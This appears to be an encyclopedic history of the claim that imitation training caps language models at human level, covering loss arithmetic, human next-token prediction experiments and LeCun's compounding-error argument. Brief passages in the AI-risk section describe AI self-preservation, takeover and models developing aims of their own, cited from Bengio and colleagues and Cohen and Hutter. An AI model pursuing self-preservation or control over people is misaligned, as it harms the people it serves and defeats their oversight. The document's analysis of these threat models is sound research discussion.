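# History and forecast record of the claim that imitation caps language models at human level

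## What the objection says

The imitation-ceiling objection is the claim that a model trained to predict human text cannot become more capable than humans. It applies to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers make mostly by training a program to predict, word by word, text that people have written. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda older than today's chatbots, states the objection for imitation in general, saying that even a perfect imitator "can only perform as well as the source it is imitating". Blunter versions appear on forums. A commenter in the thread *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reports that people often claim "GPT-8 cannot exceed human capacity", by which they mean that a scaled-up GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) would not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI,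 an AI about as generally able as a person). The commenter calls the claim technically false but still expects some limit on a model that only predicts text.

### Next-token prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

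Training needs a measure of how bad the model's predictions are, called the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over all positions in the text.

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

If the text continues with "all the", and the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77, the average loss over the two tokens is (0.82 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.54, using natural logarithms. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower this average.

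The formula has no term for truth or quality. Where a writer made a mistake, a model lowers its loss by assigning high probability to the mistake, and any probability it assigns to the correct answer does not lower the loss. Much of the objection is based on this fact.

Developers first run the procedure in pretraining, on a very large body of mostly human text. Dolma, an open English corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe, holds three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books and social media. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as often the stage that needs the most computation and data. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given but has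 had no further training.

Developers then usually train the base model on written examples of good answers, with the same loss. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that this is still imitation, now of the people paid to write the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own attempts, and developers adjust it towards whatever earns a higher score. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check of the result (a verifiable reward), such as whether it passes a test.

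### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the objection looks like this:

1. A language model learns from text that people wrote.
2. Its training has a single goal, to put high probability on what those people wrote next.
3. A model that matches the people behind the text has met that goal, so training takes it no further.
4. Learning from many people does not make a model better than the best of them.
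5. In use, the model produces what a person would probably have written.
6. Therefore the model cannot become more capable than humans.

Its critics attack different steps. Some deny that the text has to come from people (premise 1). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, suggests that models could keep learning from data they generate themselves by acting in simulations and in the real world.

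The single goal (premise 2) describes pretraining but not reinforcement learning. Bowman (2023) notes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that developers can use human ratings as the score to train a model towards helpful responses, without anyone writing such a response first. This helps because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Cunningham cites an experiment in which raters preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but he doubts that the comparison was quite fair, since the people who wrote the summaries may not have been aiming at what the raters were looking for.

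The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the idea that matching people is enough (premise 3) in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He says that predicting a person is a different task from being one. Some text reports experimental results or news that perhaps nobody could have predicted. Predicting a person's error also requires knowing that person well enough to expect it, while making the error does not. A commenter on the post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* concludes that the loss can in principle keep falling far past the human level as the predictor becomes more intelligent. Bowman adds that models already appear to be much better than people at guessing the next word. None of this settles how far a real model, with limited size and data, will get, or whether its gains in guessing words will carry over to other skills.

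Researchers can directly test whether a crowd can teach more than its best member knows (premise 4). In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They further trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on statements about invented people and places. The statements came from simulated experts, each right about only a fixed share of the facts. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

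The model could be more accurate than a single expert because the experts made different errors but agreed on correct answers, so the correct answer usually had the highest probability. The model also had to give its most probable answer every time to achieve this. When the researchers let it draw answers at random according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

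Averaging out errors fails where people share the same misconception, but Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform any individual. It can learn to answer each question as the right specialist would, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Cunningham expects such a model to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologist. A model can also combine a fact that only one expert knows with a fact that only another knows, and so answer a question that neither could. In all three cases, though, people collectively already had the necessary information. Someone who holds the objection can therefore stop claiming that a model can be no better than the best person and claim instead that it can be no better than what people know collectively, which is harder to test.

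The last assumption to be challenged is that humanlike output means human-level results (premise 5). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* already allows that an imitator can outdo people by performing the same actions faster and more reliably. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add external tools and fast search as further advantages. This reply attributes the advantage to what surrounds the text predictor, not to a change in the predictor itself.

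### Five versions

Because sceptics lean on different steps, a result that refutes one of them may leave another untouched. It helps to separate five versions.

- The objective version rests on premise 3: matching people already satisfies the training goal, so nothing pushes the model past them. A base model that outperformed the writers of its training text, with no other training, would refute it.

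- On the output version, a text predictor may know more than people but still writes what a person would have written. Cunningham has a hypothetical example. Suppose that a model has found a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. Asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it gives the astronomers' answer; asked to complete "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may give the better one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts the limit at what any conceivable human could do, which is higher than what any human in the data did, since a model might predict the writing of someone abler than anyone it has seen. To refute this version, someone would have to find a way of prompting a pure text predictor that yields answers better than any person could write.

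- According to the information version, text leaves out too much of the world for a model to learn human-level ability from it. This puts the ceiling below people. Human-level skill in some matter that text describes badly, such as how objects move and break, would refute it if the model had learned from text alone.

- The supply version is about quantity. Human text runs out, model-written text cannot replace it, and so progress levels off, at whatever height models have reached by then. One reason for the worry is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when developers train models, generation after generation, on the output of earlier ones. Genewein and colleagues list the exhaustion of good data among the things that might slow progress, though they think self-generated data may overcome it relatively smoothly. The version fails if models keep improving at the old pace after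 developers have used up the human text.

- Last, the discovery version: models can recombine what people know but cannot add to it. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), which compares models with children, treats large models as "imitation engines" that map one pattern onto another, whereas a child who copies an adult seems to work from the adult's goal and from what causes what. A correct result that nobody had known, and that was more than a rearrangement of known ones, would refute this version.

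### What "human level" can refer to

All of these claims need a measure of human ability, and writers on the subject use at least five.

- A typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
- The best specialist in one task. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, passed this standard at Go and, as *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) remarks, is not even competent at anything else.
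- One system that matches the best specialists in every field. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for something close to this, a system that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond, without help.
- The human record, meaning the best that any person or group has achieved on a task or question so far. Where a question is still open, any correct answer beats the record.
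- Learning as quickly as a person does. Jurafsky and Martin estimate that children pick up 7 to 10 words a day, mostly as a by-product of reading. Someone who read a million words a day for eighty years would get through about 29 billion, around one per cent of Dolma. A model could therefore equal an adult at many tasks and still be a far slower learner, measured by the text it needs.

Even a percentile can mislead if the comparison group is unclear. A common scale calls a system competent, expert or virtuoso when it reaches the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* presents these as shares of people outperformed, while *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives them as percentiles of skilled adults. The two readings differ greatly for a task like chess or surgery.

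Whether an imitator has passed the ceiling can also depend on the standard used. Suppose that the right answer to each of two questions is 10. Ann answers 10 and 20, and Ben answers 20 and 10, so each has an average squared error of 50. A model that has learned to give the mean of their answers says 15 both times and beats them both, with an average squared error of 25. It does not beat the best answer to each question, Ann's to the first and Ben's to the second, which has no error. Cunningham calls beating the best answer to every question the "super-strong" standard. He thinks it is the interesting one, because imitation can meet the weaker standards just by averaging out noise and combining expertise. He also points to tasks where no model could meet it, such as judging what a sentence means, where the right answer is whatever people take the sentence to mean.

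### Why the ceiling matters to AI risk

Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume systems far more capable than people, often called artificial superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and ask whether progress will level off near the human level or continue to that point. If text prediction can't take models past the human level, and the most advanced models are text predictors, then people who make these arguments need to explain how else such systems could be built.

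Cohen and Hutter (2025) see imitation as a source of safety for a related reason. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, while an advanced imitator should be a good one. Their argument is more about what an imitator would do than how capable it is. It covers only systems trained to imitate, and they say that other kinds of AI do worry them.

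Bengio and colleagues consider the hope that imitation would hold AI at the human level, and reject it. They point out that developers train models on almost all kinds of written text, not just one person's. They also argue that humanlike thinking would be enough to make AI dangerous if it ran as millions of copies that each drew on more knowledge than any one person has and exchanged information much faster than people can by speaking or writing. If such a system also had an ordinary human wish for self-preservation, it could be a serious threat without being cleverer than a person at any single step.

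Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload, such as running a copy of a model, falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years, even if the best models had stopped improving. They describe four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence: more scale, new methods, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research. A ceiling on imitation would block the first path if scale means only more text prediction. New methods could get around the ceiling by replacing imitation, and a collective could exceed human organisations even if no member were better than a person. AI-driven research would need models that can do the work of human researchers, which a ceiling at the level of the best specialists would still allow.

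## 2020–2021: First statements after GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but OpenAI had trained it the same way, on next-token prediction. Given a few worked examples in its input, it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble words, although nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. Many researchers were unimpressed at first. The essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that they scoffed at the cost of such a large model for moderate gains in test scores.

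Others focused more on the loss, which had kept falling about as fast as OpenAI's earlier experiments suggested it would. If it kept falling, it would eventually reach the score a person would get on the same text. Nobody knew what that score was, or what a model that reached it could do.

### Gwern's argument from falling loss

The best-known case for expecting intelligence from text prediction is the one Gwern made in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). It measures loss in bits per character, which means taking logarithms to base 2 and averaging over characters instead of tokens. A program that guesses blindly needs 8 bits for each character. Once it has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes every five characters or so, it needs about 5. Learning to spell brings it down to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits,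 sentences begin to make sense. (Gwern gives these numbers only as illustrations.)

After that the gains become tiny, but they require more understanding. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that always gets the pronoun right beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that someone in a story has died gains less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern put people at about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 better than the models. His figure is near the bottom of the 0.6 to 1.3 range that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 by having people guess the next character in a text. On Gwern's account, the gap contained everything that models still got wrong, such as cause and effect, common sense and other people's schemes. If a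 model closed it, he asked, "how could we say that it doesn't truly understand everything?"

Gwern had not always found this argument convincing. It shows that a low enough loss would require intelligence, but not that any real model will reach that loss. Training might need more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing surface facts without learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 had gained so many abilities just from scaling up the same kind of training.

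He then estimated how far there was to go. OpenAI's formula for the loss gives 1.73 per token for GPT-3, and 1.24 for a model trained with a thousand times as much computation, which Gwern thought would still fall short of people. He had no human score for the same text, so he guessed from other tests that GPT-3 made about twice a person's error. That put people at 0.86. With $x$ as the multiple of GPT-3's computation (3,640 in the formula's units), he solved

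$$2.57\,(3640\,x)^{-0.048} = 0.86, \qquad x \approx 2{,}200{,}000.$$

Gwern extrapolated that someone could afford this in 2027 if the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, or in 2038 if they waited for the price to fall to about a billion dollars. He himself called the extrapolation irresponsible.

He says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was about a quarter. The mistake made his case look weaker than it was, because the next thousandfold increase would cut the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, or by 28%, slightly more than the drop that had impressed him.

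### Where is human level?

Also in 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, where human level would be on the curves in the GPT-3 paper. The first answer came from a slide by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which gave a perplexity of 12 for people, 20.5 for GPT-3 and about 36 for GPT-2. Perplexity is the loss converted into a number of options, so a perplexity of 12 means being as unsure of the next word as if choosing among 12 equally likely words.

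Gwern replied that the slide compared different texts. GPT-3's figure came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and the human figure from another collection, the One Billion Word Benchmark. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, later found a worse problem. Participants in the study behind the figure of 12 rated how human various sentences sounded rather than predicting words. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some early language models, then extended it far beyond the best of those models to reach a "human" perplexity.

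Gwern's own estimate had similar weaknesses. It relied partly on LAMBADA, a test in which the model guesses a missing word in a long passage. OpenAI had put human perplexity on LAMBADA at 1 to 2 without giving a source. Lukas Finnveden, who also made forecasts from the GPT-3 results, called Gwern's extrapolation weird. It started from GPT-3's LAMBADA score but assumed that loss on the test would fall only as fast as on ordinary text, when it was falling much faster.

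Another reader concluded, contrary to Gwern, that GPT-3 was probably already superhuman at predicting text. At four characters per token, GPT-3's loss is 1.73 / (4 × ln 2) = 0.62 bits per character, below a published estimate of 0.65 to 1.10 for people. This calculation also compares different texts, and four characters per token is only a rough figure. Estimates in the thread therefore ranged from twice a person's error to less than a person's.

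Kokotajlo cared about the answer because he suspected that nothing short of a human-level AGI could predict internet text as well as a person does. If so, a GPT-4, 5 or 6 that reached the human score would have to be a human-level AGI. GPT-3 plainly wasn't one, so if it already predicted text better than people, his suspicion was false, and even a GPT-7 might have massive blind spots. He would then expect AGI to take a bit longer.

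Gwern agreed that a model might make up for poor reasoning by memorising enough quotations and stock phrases, and that a low loss would then no longer be a sign of intelligence. But he did not think GPT-3 had reached the human score.

### Redwood's measurement

Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, settled most of this in 2022 by having people predict the next token themselves. In their first experiment, 60 players went through random passages of web text, guessing the most likely next token at each point and then seeing the right answer. Of their 18,530 guesses, 29% were right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same text. (The first write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gave its score as 49%.) GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven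 people made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may come from tokens being an awkward unit for people. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of the drop came from removing awkward tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

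A model's loss depends on the probabilities it assigns, and not just on its best guess. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment worked them out from comparisons. Players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the true one and one from GPT-2's smallest version, and said how likely each was to be the true one. Enough of these ratios determine the probability of the true token. Suppose that there were only three tokens, and that a player thought the true one four times as likely as the second and twice as likely as the third. The player's probability for the true token would then be

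$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.57.$$

The actual calculation used only a sample of likely alternatives and treated all 54 participants as having the same beliefs. People scored worse than both the smallest GPT-2 and a two-layer toy model. This result is less reliable than the first because players could choose only among eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%, some found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence. It is also hard to reconcile with Shannon's range, which the first write-up converts to a perplexity per token between 7 and 60. However, Shannon used a different text, and his two subjects were his wife and an engineer who may have been unusually good at the task.

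Readers of the first write-up objected that Go professionals train for years before anyone compares them with a program, while these players had trained for hours. One also argued that the brain may predict words very well during reading without being able to report its predictions in a game. Reading times give some idea of these predictions without asking for a guess, because people read a word faster when they expect it. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that better language models used to match reading times better, but that this relationship reversed from about 2022. Text is more predictable to the newer models than to readers.

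Oh and Linzen attribute the difference mainly to memory. A 12-year-old has encountered at most 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", such a model predicts "Tupelo", a fact many readers never knew or have forgotten. It can also recall the exact wording of a passage thousands of words back.

These results count against the objective version of the objection. A model that only matched people at prediction could still reduce its loss a lot, so training does not stop at that point. But the results are weak evidence about other abilities. The small models that beat every player could not write coherently for long, because writing well is a different task. It takes only one sensible continuation, while prediction requires weighing all the plausible ones. Much of the prediction score depends on guessing an author's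 word choice and sentence structure, which has little practical use. One reader compared this to tennis, arguing that nobody would call a robot a human-level player for predicting an expert's next muscle movement better than people can.

Kokotajlo's condition had therefore been met, so reaching the human score could not be taken to mark the arrival of AGI, and Gwern's target of 0.86 could not be used to predict when AGI would arrive. Gwern's more basic claim survives because it was about the last, hardest fractions of a bit, which a model can still miss while beating people on average. The result removed one reason to expect AGI soon, but it gave no reason to expect slow progress or a late arrival.

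### The exchange under Finnveden's post

Finnveden (2020) had meanwhile turned from the training score to tests of useful skills. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he plotted the accuracy of eight models of different sizes from the GPT-3 paper on eleven kinds of task against their loss, then extended the curves to larger models. The tasks included translation, answering questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. He warned that none of them tested the limits of human ability, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence of superhuman performance. His best guess was that a model with near-perfect scores would still be a lot worse than people at many important things.

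A reader who claimed to know very little about AI then raised the question behind the objection, asking how a scaled-up GPT would ever become more intelligent than the people who produced the data it learns from.

The reply called this a good question and granted much of it. It compared the situation to training an image classifier on human-written labels. Such a classifier can become cheaper and more consistent than people, and more accurate than a typical person because individual mistakes average out, but it can't become vastly better than people at classifying images. *The Scaling Hypothesis* mentions an example of the modest gain, a Google classifier called BiT that agreed with corrected labels for a well-known set of photographs more often than the original labels did.

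To get further, the reply suggested starting with a GPT-like model and then training it on a task with something like reinforcement learning. Predicting the internet might already have given the model superhuman abilities that did not show in its output. No single person could predict every next word on the internet as well as possible, so a perfect predictor would have to be superhuman at least at that task. The second stage could teach the model to use such abilities in ways that people wouldn't. The reply also raised the less welcome possibility that a large enough model, trained for long enough, might develop aims of its own and "want" to use its abilities in unhuman ways without any second stage.

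The reader accepted that a model could have superhuman abilities in some domains without showing them, but doubted that this would scale very far.

This short exchange already separates what a model can do from what it tends to write, which is the distinction between the objective and output versions. It also includes the concession that copying people's answers gives only a limited advantage, and the suggestion that a different kind of training could provide the rest. That limited advantage can still be large when people's errors differ enough, as Abreu and colleagues later found with their simulated experts. The comparison with classifiers also somewhat understates what text contains. A label records only what a person thought the picture showed, while a news report or a table of measurements includes facts that don't depend on anyone's judgment.

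### nostalgebraist's doubts about scale

A more detailed sceptical case came from a blogger who had run a succession of GPT models as a chatbot and read tens of thousands of their outputs. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, wrote most of it in July 2021 and posted it unfinished that November, with a note that he no longer fully endorsed every claim. He set out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

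1. Developers can keep lowering the loss just by adding computation and data.
2. This could continue until the loss reaches the true randomness of text, with every pattern learned.
3. A model that had learned every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities. It would have to be able to write an advanced mathematics textbook, for example, or both sides of a debate between leading economists.
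4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

He accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. So he did not believe that imitation sets a ceiling in principle, but he questioned how much ability each reduction in loss would add. The first three steps matter a great deal if a noticeably smarter model takes ten times the computation, but not at all if it takes 10<sup>100</sup> times. The abilities people care about might also depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

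Enthusiasts believed the fourth step because GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist thought the evidence for this was poor. Most of it came from prompting, which tests both whether the model can do a task and whether it can guess which task the user has in mind. Another blogger, janus, had found that GPT-3's worst translation failures came when it never attempted a translation, and that extra examples helped mostly by making the request clear. On most tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller that had been fine-tuned on each task. Either prompting failed to show most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little.

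He thought that prompts hide ability because a good predictor has to reproduce writers' mistakes, so much of its task is "figuring out which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now". This is again the output version of the claim, but he used it to argue that tests underestimate models.

From this he predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the kind of routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. He expected them to produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, with little coming of it. Later models proved that expectation wrong. As an example of GPT-3's failures, he used its plot summary of a Harry Potter film, in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital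 wing, before the text becomes a bland film review. He predicted that GPT-4 would still make mistakes like these, only slightly less often.

He expected improvement to be gradual because the loss penalises a model most for what it is worst at. Extra capacity therefore goes first to the model's weakest subjects, making it passable at everything before it is excellent at anything. In November he added that BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had already shown sudden jumps in ability on some tasks at around 100 billion weights.

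In a long comment, janus defended the fourth step with a calculation. If a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time will succeed in fewer than 3 attempts in 100,000. At 99% it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 90%. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy can therefore make a useless model reliable quite suddenly. janus also reported that GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when asked in plain English and 76% of the time when the request looked like programming documentation, so the plain request understated its ability.

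nostalgebraist said that he had not thought of the point about long tasks. But he still doubted that a text predictor would learn to reason by itself. His own thinking, he wrote, felt like a game between a "babbler" that produces plausible sentences and a "critic" that throws most of them out. GPT had only the babbler. By the time it could notice that it was making a bad argument, the argument was already on the page, and it had no way to take it back. He suspected that a predictor like this works better as one part of a larger system, with something else doing the checking. janus agreed with a good deal of this, but saw GPT as the seed from which someone could build such a system.

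## 2022–2023: LeCun's case that text is too narrow and errors pile up

nostalgebraist had doubted that a program which only writes the next word could catch its own bad arguments. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned a similar doubt into a formula. In 2022, with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he had already argued for the information version of the objection, that text leaves out too much of the world. Both arguments put the limit below people, not at their level. They apply only to models that write text token by token. Speaking at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, had no doubt that machines of some other kind will eventually surpass people in every domain.

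### What language leaves out

Browning and LeCun published *AI and the limits of language* in August 2022, after a Google engineer had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA a person. They treat language as one of several ways to record information. It works well for describing objects, their properties and the relations between them, but poorly for irregular shapes, the workings of a complicated mechanism or the movements needed to surf a wave. Pictures and recordings capture some of this, and practised skill captures more. For example, reading the score of a piece of music, hearing it and being able to play it are different ways of knowing it.

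On this account, people can communicate through such a limited medium because they share an understanding they never put into words. In "the box was in the pen", "pen" could mean a writing pen or a playpen, and readers choose the playpen because they know how big boxes are. A language model has only other text to work this out from.

Browning and LeCun concede that a model must have learned something about solving puzzles if it regularly predicts the right answer, since a puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones. They call this understanding genuine but shallow, like that of a student who has picked up the jargon. They write that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

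Some of their evidence was soon out of date. They wrote that models could explain long division but not do it, and that models could remember only about a paragraph of text, far less than Oh and Linzen report for newer models. In a later debate with LeCun, which The Decoder reported, Adam Brown pointed out that models now solve Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun granted that models have superhuman knowledge in text form, but he did not grant that they understand physical reality.

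LeCun has also narrowed the claim. His 2024 slides list reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things these models are not good for. In a 2026 interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he made an exception for mathematics and coding, where he thinks reasoning is more or less the manipulation of symbols. This exception is big because much of AI research is code and mathematics, so a model could help to build its successors even if it had learned very little about how objects move.

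The central disagreement is whether text implies things it doesn't state. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, Fridman suggests that it does. If he knocks over a cup, someone will joke about it, and from enough such jokes a reader could work out that cups fall and break. LeCun answers that people don't write down what everyone already knows, and that most of what babies learn about objects is absent from text. He accepts that a model can learn by reading that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but expects it to fail in less obvious cases.

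Neither of them had a measurement, and getting one is harder now that developers also train leading models on images. LeCun regards this as cheating, with language serving as a crutch for poor vision systems. If such a model handled physical problems well, that would not refute his claim about models trained only on text.

LeCun's arguments do not depend on the claim that the training objective causes the cap. He told Fridman that a system can probably build a model of the world through prediction, but most probably not by predicting words. He was objecting to text as the training data. An objective that always rewarded further improvement would not supply the information that text lacks, while adding the right video might supply it without changing what the objective rewards.

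### Text and eyesight in bytes

LeCun supports the claim with a calculation. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds, and that two million nerve fibres carry signals from the eyes. In 2024 he assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. By 2026 he had lowered that to 1 byte a second and was using a larger amount of training text, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

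| Version | Training text | Vision by age four | Vision compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, LeCun | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes | 20 MB a second, 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes in all | about 50 times as much |
| 2026, IT之家 | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 6–9 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes | 2 MB a second, 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes in all | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |

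LeCun rounds both 2026 totals to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and calls them equal. The earlier fiftyfold gap has almost vanished, mostly because he cut his figure for the eye tenfold, but he draws the same conclusion. He now argues that a small child has taken in as much data by looking around as a model gets from nearly all public text.

It's not clear how much follows from that, because bytes measure storage, not how much there is to learn. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 2.5 bits, while the three bytes that store a token are 24 bits. By that rough standard, a good predictor could guess about nine-tenths of the stored text, leaving about 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of new information. Visual data must compress much more, since one moment looks very like the next.

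Fridman raised this objection, and LeCun agreed that text is the more compressed of the two. However, he thinks this counts against text, because a system that learns by prediction needs redundancy to find structure. He has a point, since pure noise has no redundancy and a system can learn nothing from it. But a child who stared at a blank wall for four years would receive just as many bytes by this arithmetic and would learn almost nothing. Prediction has also worked very well on text, as LeCun says.

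LeCun's own research is another reason to distrust the comparison. Visual data is plentiful, with 16,000 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every 30 minutes. Yet LeCun told Gamble that he spent about ten years trying to get systems to learn from video by predicting pixels, and essentially failed. When someone lets go of a balanced pen, a system can predict that it will fall but not which way, and training the system to predict every detail makes it model noise. LeCun now wants systems to discard such details, and if he is right, a good learner discards most of those 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.

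People blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still reach adult intelligence. LeCun could point to touch, which he says has a similar bandwidth, but the visual data would still not be a requirement. Better evidence for his view is his observation that models can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. This suggests that text and experience teach different things, as the essay argued, and that point doesn't depend on the byte counts.

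### The compounding-error formula

LeCun's other argument would hold even if text contained everything worth knowing. He gave it in March 2023 to open a debate at New York University on whether language models need sensory grounding. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* preserves the thread in which he set it out. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers are a small part of it. Suppose that each new token has a probability $e$ of leaving that part, and that there is no way back. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

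$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). The chance halves about every 69 tokens, so at 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, it is 0.004%.

LeCun accepted that training, including on human ratings, can make $e$ smaller. At $e = 0.001$, the chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct is back up to 37%. But he held that training can't remove the exponential decay, and in his 2024 slides he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His alternative is a system that plans its answer in an abstract form before putting it into words. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he made the same case in September 2025.

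janus had used the same multiplication in 2021 to defend scaling, since small gains in per-token accuracy become large gains on long tasks. Both uses of the arithmetic are correct. The formula limits the length of answer a model can manage to roughly $1/e$ tokens, and this limit rises whenever $e$ falls. It gives a fixed ceiling only if $e$ stops falling.

People make mistakes too, and the same formula would apply to an author who couldn't revise. So the argument puts models below people only if people can revise and models can't. It also differs from the objective version, because it concerns how a model writes rather than whom it learned from. Even a model trained on the flawless prose of a superhuman author would have an $e$ above zero.

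### Are the errors independent, and are they final?

The Stanford blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: $e$ is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption".

The argument can in fact do without independence. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leaves the correct part of the tree, given that the earlier tokens have all stayed in it. Then

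$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t),$$

however the errors depend on one another. This product shrinks exponentially if $e_t$ always stays above some fixed value. If $e_t$ falls fast enough, the product levels off instead. With $e_t = 0.01/t^2$, for example, it never drops below 98%, no matter how long the answer gets.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real text is closer to the second case. They think that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, where the answer could go several ways, and that the context nearly determines the rest. They therefore use two error rates, with $k$ for the number of key tokens:

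$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{\,n-k}.$$

If 20 of 1,000 tokens are key and each has a 1% chance of error, while each of the others has a 0.01% chance, the answer is correct about 74% of the time. LeCun's formula, which applies the 1% rate to every token, gives 0.004%. How well this example describes a real task depends on how fast $k$, the number of key tokens, grows with length.

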